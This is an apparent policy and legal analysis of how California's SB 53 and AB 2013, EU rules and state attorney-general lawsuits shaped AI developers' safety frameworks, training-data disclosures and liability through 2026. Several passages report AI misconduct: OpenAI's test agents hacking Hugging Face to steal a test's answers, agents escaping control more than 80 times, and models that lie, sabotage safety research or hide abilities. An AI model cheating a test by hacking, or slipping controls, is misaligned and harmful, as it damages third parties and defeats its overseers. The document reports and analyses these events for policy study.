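xAI's December framework began as a light edit of its August one. xAI (2025) opened the August text with a promise to take safety seriously and an outline of its policies for "significant risks". In the December text, xAI (2025) kept those sentences almost word for word, inserted "including catastrophic risks", changed the title, and added a statement that the framework complies with California's act.

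Anthropic wrote a separate framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified the company as the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as model weight security and incident handling. Anthropic wrote that much of it "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

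Google DeepMind revised its existing framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The April 2026 update raised the security standard for some models and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, calls that section thin.

### What is new in OpenAI's framework

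OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and presumably relied on its Preparedness Framework until then. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The new document serves as both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. The Code is a set of voluntary commitments that helps companies show they comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

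Some of the wording can be traced to one law or the other. OpenAI's description of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, the same list that appears in SB 53. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. The EU's Code mentions manipulation, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

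OpenAI's framework is less complete on internal use, which SB 53 requires frameworks to address. It covers released models, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. The framework might therefore not cover a model that was dangerously good at finding software flaws if only OpenAI's staff used it and it didn't circumvent oversight.

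The part on incidents is more concrete. OpenAI has a response plan in which staff assess reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, investigate the cause, and decide whether the law requires OpenAI to notify anyone. If OpenAI wrote this plan because of SB 53, the law changed a process, the second step on the four-step scale. But OpenAI doesn't say when it adopted the plan or who decides whether an incident is reportable.

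OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the framework, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees the important ones. The company publishes each material change with its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on who approves a model's release. A state lawyer could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding, while OpenAI could answer that the appendix only offers background.

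OpenAI also commits in the framework not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through "a holistic judgment", and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts. Deterrence theory predicted this kind of cautious wording.

### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a framework published under SB 53, which the act requires them to follow, and a separate voluntary policy that they can revise at any time. Anthropic says its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

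Publishing legally binding and voluntary commitments in separate documents could let companies make more ambitious promises. Suppose a company wants to promise ten safety tests before each release but can guarantee only six. If the law applied to everything it published, a cautious lawyer would cut the list to six. With two documents, the company can publish all ten and be legally bound to only six. The public is better off if the company usually runs the other four, but worse off if people trust a promise that the company later drops.

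In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the split between legal frameworks and voluntary policies has weakened companies' commitments. Her article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework was easy to comply with from the start.

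In February 2026 Anthropic publicly dropped the central promise of its voluntary policy, to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Two months earlier it had written that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could mean pausing while competitors kept building.

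Anthropic would probably have dropped its pause promise even if the promise had been in the framework that SB 53 requires. The act lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published its reasons anyway. The act offers more protection when a company breaks a promise without rewriting it. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. Under SB 53, xAI would have had to defend that reading to the attorney general or change the rule first.

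Even a binding framework can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. The group's complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework that same month also depends on disputed wording.

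Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as one does for American accounting. She acknowledges policy analyst Dean Ball's opposing argument that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best safety practices. But an independent body could revise its standards more often than a legislature could, so Ball's argument is weaker against her proposal than against detailed rules in a statute.

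### The Summer 2026 grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assesses these frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven reviewers. They graded each area against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Under "safety frameworks", the reviewers considered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work.

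| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The index credits the five American companies with publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but finds the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned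 promises to pause unilaterally.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, so its overall grades predate SB 53's start date, while those in the new edition came after it. Between the two editions, the grades of the five American companies changed little overall: one improved, two stayed level and two got worse. This comparison is a poor test of the law because the overall grade includes many things that SB 53 does not regulate, and the new edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, which backed SB 53.

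### Who posted training-data summaries

AB 2013 requires developers to answer 12 questions about their training data, including its sources, its size, when they collected it, and whether they bought or licensed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted documents by the deadline of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. AI CERTs, a training company, also lists Meta, Stability, Midjourney and Character.AI. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, had posted a numbered statement by 22 December. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, xAI sued to block the law but also posted a summary.

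OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs. It lists the sources of the training data as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data, and gives the total as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI does not say whether it bought or licensed the partners' data, and gives a single year, 2021, for when it first used its datasets.

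Anthropic's document is longer than OpenAI's and answers the questions one by one. For example, it says that Anthropic collects web pages with its own crawler. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither company named a single dataset, and predicted that other developers would copy their approach. Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers products from advertising to YouTube. But Google states, as Shen and colleagues note, that some of its datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information, while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote only that theirs may.

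Johnston argues that Anthropic's document is inaccurate as well as vague. Anthropic put its training data at "billions of tokens". Meta trained a model released in 2024 on 15 trillion, so Anthropic's real figure is very probably thousands of times higher. Anthropic referred readers to each model's report for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the report on Claude Opus 4.7. The document also doesn't clearly cover books that Anthropic bought and scanned, or the pirated books that led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

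His claim that an AI wrote the document is less important, because the missing dates and the wrong scale would be defects whoever wrote it. The claim rests mainly on a detector with an advertised false-positive rate of one in 10,000, from which he infers a 99.99 percent chance that he is right. That doesn't follow, because the chance also depends on how common AI-written documents of this kind are.

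Shen and colleagues report that, after industry objections, lawmakers changed the required "description" of datasets to a "high-level summary" and let companies give the number of data points as a range. These changes made it easier for companies to give vague answers.

### When ignoring the law would pay

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement by January 2026, and would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under that law go up to $2,500 per violation. If a missing summary counted as one violation, a company could rationally ignore AB 2013 and pay the fine. If a court counted a separate violation for each of a million Californian users, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

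Most large developers still posted something, as deterrence theory predicted, but a detailed summary could be expensive. If naming its datasets raised a company's chance of a copyright case like Anthropic's by one percentage point, its expected costs would rise by $15 million, far more than the fine for a single violation. A company weighing only these costs would reveal as little as possible to copyright holders, and the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted look much like what such a company would publish.

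Companies have answered somewhat more specific questions in the EU than in California, because the EU requires a training-data summary on a fixed form. xAI filed one for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, while still suing California. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, by Maynard, compares 11 such filings. OpenAI, Meta and xAI each reported using public, licensed, private third-party, crawled, user and synthetic data. OpenAI's California summary had not separated licensed data from other partners' data.

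The European form still gives little information about the size of the training data. Its middle band runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens. Its top band has no upper limit and includes both Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. The fixed form makes companies easier to compare, but it doesn't require them to name every dataset.

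### California, Europe and the Seoul pledge

The evidence that AB 2013 led developers to publish new documents is stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI all cite the law in theirs. EU rules did not require the January statements about older models, because developers have until August 2027 to file summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. These companies very probably took the first step on the four-step scale because of California's law, although they disclosed little that outsiders did not already know.

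The evidence that SB 53 affected what developers published is more mixed. Anthropic and xAI published new frameworks within the two weeks before the act took effect, and both named the act. But each company already had a framework, and xAI had published its first draft and a fuller version after joining the Seoul pledge. The pledge had no legal force, and Gallagher reports that the fuller version was six months late, so SB 53 may have made later updates more punctual.

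The timing of OpenAI's framework fits the EU's rules better than California's. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed the EU's Code in summer 2025. OpenAI published the framework five months after California's deadline and nine weeks before the EU could begin enforcing its rules. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which for a developer with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. But the list of crimes in OpenAI's framework came from California's act, so the act influenced at least some of the text.

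A company could have written most of a compliant framework without California's law. METR (2025) published a template in August 2025, before SB 53 passed, and based it mainly on the EU's Code. By June 2026, xAI (2026) was using terms from the Code in its own framework. The law firm Steptoe advised companies to consider the two sets of rules together (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*), and a company that follows this advice will produce one document in response to both.

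EU rules don't fully explain why developers published frameworks either. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code in July 2025 but still published a more detailed framework by June 2026. This is only modest evidence that California's laws had an effect, because Meta must obey the underlying EU law whether or not it signs. Mistral, a French company, is also subject to EU law but has no full framework, though its models may be too small for the heavier EU duties.

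### Evidence that would isolate California's effect

A researcher could start with the topics that only California requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored frameworks written after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria. Someone could score the 2026 versions in the same way, and separate the criteria that only SB 53 requires from those that no law requires. The estimated effect of California would be

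(*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁)

where *C* is the average score on the criteria specific to California, *N* is the average on the criteria no law requires, and the numbers mark the earlier and later versions. If *C* rose from 20 to 45 percent and *N* from 30 to 40 percent, the estimate would be 15 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the method assumes that both scores would have risen equally without the law. The EU's rules overlap with SB 53 so much that few criteria may belong to California alone.

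Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and already published most of what it requires, so its compliance is little evidence that the law changed what developers do. Meta had lobbied against California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups, while xAI took no public position on SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). A new test or approval stage at Meta or xAI would be better evidence of such a change.

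The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. A dated memo in which a lawyer told engineers to add a test because of SB 53 would be stronger evidence than any comparison of published texts. So would the first risk summaries that developers sent to Cal OES, compared with their earlier internal assessments. The state keeps those summaries confidential, so a lawsuit or a former employee may be the most likely source.

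## State attorneys general against model developers

By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI. States have put legal pressure on model developers almost entirely through older general law, such as consumer-protection acts and public nuisance. The one public accusation under California's SB 53 came from a watchdog group, and the state has announced no action on it.

| Date | Event | Law invoked |
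|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Law on charities |
| February 2026 | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking its safety framework | SB 53 |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive-practices act, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance |
| 3 August 2026 | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law, in general terms |
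| September 2026 | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena | State law in general |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Consumer-protection acts |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance |

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese investor, depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026.

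The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, and said it had done so after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. The restructuring went ahead that October, with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order precautions or halt a model's release.

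OpenAI's need for state consent to restructure probably gave attorneys general the most influence any state has had over a model developer. About $20 billion depended on the restructuring, 20,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But few developers are charities that need such consent, so the opportunity is unlikely to recur. Some of the conditions also confirmed what OpenAI already did. In 2024 it had given its safety committee the power to delay releases, and the agreement made that power harder to take away.

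In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argues that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission, and that evidence from Elon Musk's suit against Altman supports this view. The Hugging Face intrusion two months later suggested a different weakness, because the agents ran on experimental models and the power to halt a release does little to prevent damage that a model does during testing.

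### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. CEO Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, presumably OpenAI's framework for SB 53 at the time. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

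OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its reading, the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

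Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to know how autonomous the model was. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

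OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release, which SB 53 allows. Still, a court might hesitate to fine a company for following one of two plausible readings of its own rule, and that gives developers a reason to word their rules ambiguously. Bonta's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's only known response was to explain what its framework meant.

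### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. According to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state accuses them of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The state alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it.

Four of the ten counts are under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General says the case rests only on Florida law, so it does not involve SB 53.

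The defective design count concerns the model most directly. Florida argues that OpenAI could have built a safer chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida cites the Preparedness Framework as evidence that OpenAI neglected its own testing rules. No law required OpenAI to follow that document in 2024, but a state can still use it to argue that the company's public assurances were false.

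In one count under its deceptive-practices act, Florida alleges that OpenAI violated federal privacy rules by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state can bring this claim under its own act because the act treats a breach of certain other laws against unfair practices as an unfair practice in itself. Florida is therefore seeking penalties under state law.

Penalties can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its under-13s use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state also wants an injunction, and many of the practices it objects to, such as the lack of adequate age checks and parental consent, concern the product itself.

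### After the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks after the first press reports cited in their letter. They noted that OpenAI had tested the agents without the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking.

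In the letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked the company to stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Developers use such tests to learn whether a model is dangerous, so a company that stopped them would know less about what it was releasing. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes but named none. Texas's attorney general signed the letter, but it does not mention the state's AI act, most of whose prohibitions require intent.

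On 21 August, 18 days after the letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the act should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the act to cover models in training. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. The Next Web reported that no other major AI laboratory had called for changes to the act.

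OpenAI had good commercial reasons to ask for the amendment. It was already rewriting its own safety rules because of the hack, and an amended act would make its competitors take similar precautions. Bradford observed the same motive in companies that had paid to comply with European rules. A request to legislators also takes little effort and commits the company to nothing until they act. Even so, the duty OpenAI requested would have applied to its own most embarrassing incident, and a company that only wanted to look cooperative would not ask for that much.

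California attorney general Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he said he was watching consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights across the industry. He served an investigative subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he was also looking at Anthropic and called the subject "a top priority for our office".

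### Eight suits in eight courts

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. Six of them had signed the August letter. The suits rest on state consumer-protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). None of the states could have relied on SB 53, because only California's attorney general can enforce it.

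The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also brought the summer's hacking into the cases (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Their campaign imitates the 2023 litigation against Meta but is smaller, with eight states compared to 42 attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Such litigation can still become very expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

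Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI can't expect a change of party in one state to end the pressure.

### California's suit

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute in its caption. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the intrusion, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state seeks civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI operates.

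California has so far brought its largest AI case, against OpenAI, under laws that are not specific to AI. The caption and opening allegations don't mention SB 53, and the main press accounts report no claim under it. The act could still enter the case indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a state lawyer can use a breach of another statute to prove a violation, much as Florida did with the federal privacy rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, failing to follow it might also violate SB 53.

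A court order may matter more than the penalties. At the Unfair Competition Law's maximum of $2,500 per violation, the 80 or so incidents that Bonta cites would come to about $200,000, although the total could be much larger if a court counted misleading statements to customers separately. An order could require OpenAI to cut its test systems off from the internet or have people watch the most dangerous tests. That would be a change of process, the second step on the four-step scale. It would also protect websites in every state, since OpenAI has no reason to adopt these safeguards only for Californians.

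California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, even a large legal department with subpoena powers could not quickly get a developer to hand over the records that would show what had gone wrong.

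### What caused OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has made several changes since 2025, and most have more than one plausible cause.

OpenAI's child-safety measures began before any state sued. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by steps the company had taken after a private suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). ChatGPT already had parental controls when Florida sued, and the state opens its complaint by disputing OpenAI's claims about them. The private suit came first, but state pressure may have helped, since Bonta had been talking to Altman about children's safety while reviewing the company's restructuring.

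In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. This was a product change, the third step on the scale, or the fourth if OpenAI made it nationwide because of one state's suit. It came two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did, so of these suits only Florida's could have prompted it. By October OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits, and it had seen from Meta's troubles what a technology company could face over harm to children. Without internal records, nobody can say how much Florida's suit contributed to the change.

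OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion owes more to the intrusion itself than to the state attorneys general. OpenAI told ABC News that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, published technical reports and an independent report, and notified affected organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). It had disclosed the event in July, before the 15 attorneys general wrote. A company whose agents have broken into another firm has reasons to repair its test environment even if no state complains, because its engineers want to prevent another intrusion and its customers are reading the news. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry, and a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face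 Attack* (2026).

The states' influence is easier to see in what the public has learned. Bonta's complaint reveals that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's reporting system had produced no comparable public figure. Bonta's office obtained the number within about two months through an investigation under general law, despite the alleged stonewalling.

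No binding agreement or court order yet links any particular change at OpenAI, other than the restructuring, to a state's demands in the way the 2022 settlement did for Clearview. California's suit was less than three weeks old in early December.

### OpenAI's defences and the problem of predictability

OpenAI's main reply to California is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also reported attacks by their models. OpenAI also says that most of its incidents were of low severity with little or no impact, and that it has been open about them and responsive to the attorney general. It replied similarly to the eight states, describing its protections for young users as "industry-leading" and asking for policies that cover the whole industry.

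Similar accidents at other companies do not show that OpenAI took enough care, and they may even help the state's case, because a risk that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. They are a better argument against using lawsuits to make policy. If Anthropic and Meta ran equally risky tests, a judgment against OpenAI alone would leave their duties uncertain, whereas an amended SB 53 would bind all three companies at once.

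Suits filed after harm occurs also give developers little guidance beforehand. A company that wants to test a model's hacking ability next month can't learn from the nuisance statute whether a software barrier is enough or whether the test computers must have no internet connection. A San Francisco court may decide the question years later, for a different model. Courts in nine other states could each take a different view of what makes a chatbot safe enough for a 15-year-old, and the developer might have to follow the strictest or build separate versions. A small developer would find this harder than OpenAI does, because it can't afford lawyers in ten states.

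California Attorney General Rob Bonta has defended the variety of state rules. According to *Calif. AG defends 'patchwork' of state regulations around AI* (Miller, 2025), he told a legal conference that developers and users of AI could both be liable for harm, and that California should lead while the federal government does not act. General law also has an advantage over a detailed statute because it can apply to events that legislators did not foresee, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which the state did not consider reportable under SB 53.

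The objection is also weaker against claims of deception than against claims of nuisance or defective design. A company can easily predict that advertising supervision it doesn't provide will get it into legal trouble. It can comply by supervising its tests as promised, or by promising less. California and Florida have both quoted OpenAI's safety assurances against it.

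## What courts and the Constitution allow

A court can strike down a local AI rule because state law forbids it, because federal law overrides it, or because it breaks the US Constitution's limits on burdening interstate trade, compelling speech or treating people unequally. xAI has brought the main cases against state laws that bind model developers, and none has produced a final ruling, so much of the doctrine comes from older cases about mortgages, cars, pork and carbon emissions.

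### Cities and their own states

A city has only the powers its state gives it. California courts strike down a local law if it duplicates or contradicts state law, or enters a field that state law fully occupies. In *American Financial Services Association v. City of Oakland* (2005), the California Supreme Court used this test to strike down Oakland's limits on predatory mortgage lending. The state's lending act did not mention local rules, but the court inferred that the legislature wanted one set of rules for the whole state.

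SB 53 expressly overrides local rules, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could not, for example, require OpenAI to rehearse its response to an escaped model. The clause would not stop the city from regulating chatbots that befriend children, or a small drug-design model whose maker is not a frontier developer. But California has its own statute on chatbots, so a company could argue, as the lenders did in Oakland, that the state had taken over the field.

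Texas gives its cities less freedom to regulate AI. TRAIGA overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems, so Austin could not require bias audits as New York City's Local Law 144 does, even though TRAIGA requires none.

A city has more freedom as a customer. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the US Supreme Court let Boston reserve half the jobs on city-funded building projects for its own residents, because Boston was spending its own money and not regulating a market. A city could likewise refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer supplies test results or accepts an outside audit. Cities can also regulate local employers where the state permits it, as New York City does. Their control over land use lets them refuse a permit for a data centre or limit its noise, which affects where a developer puts its computers but not what its models do.

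### Federal statutes and presidential orders

Federal law can override state law in three ways, one of which is for Congress to say so expressly, as it did in 1978 for airlines' "rates, routes, or services". *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) points out that even that act left most state aviation law in place, including rules on damaged luggage and airport zoning.

Courts can also find that federal regulation is extensive enough to occupy a whole field. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, for example. But in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court let California block new plants because the state's reasons were economic.

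A state rule fails if nobody could obey both it and a federal rule, or if it obstructs what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under local law because her 1987 car had no airbag. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with, though older federal statutes still limit some of them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, because Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 would help a model developer less, because a chatbot's answer is arguably the developer's own content. Florida's claim about children's data also depends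 on a federal statute that overrides inconsistent state liability. In *Jones v. Google*, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) let similar claims proceed because they matched the federal rules, but Florida's courts don't have to follow that decision.

A president alone cannot override state AI laws. The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but not presidential instructions. When President George W. Bush directed state courts to obey an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners, Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can therefore direct federal agencies to oppose state AI laws, but SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

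The order led the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), the founding memo gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with federal policy. The Task Force still has to show that a law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, because a judge can't strike down a law for being inconsistent with policy. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time.

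### A model trained in another state

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state may not control farming beyond its borders. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects in other states.

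The justices divided over a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. California won by five votes to four. Three of the five thought that judges cannot weigh farmers' financial losses against voters' moral concerns, and the other two thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim continue. The *Pike* test survived because the dissenters and the two justices who found no substantial burden all accepted it.

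Suppose California required a $10 million outside safety test before anyone could offer a frontier model to Californians. A company that trained its model in Texas could pay for the test or stay out of California, much as an Iowa farmer can change his pigs' pens to meet California's standards or sell the pork elsewhere. Courts would probably uphold the rule if it applied equally to developers based in California.

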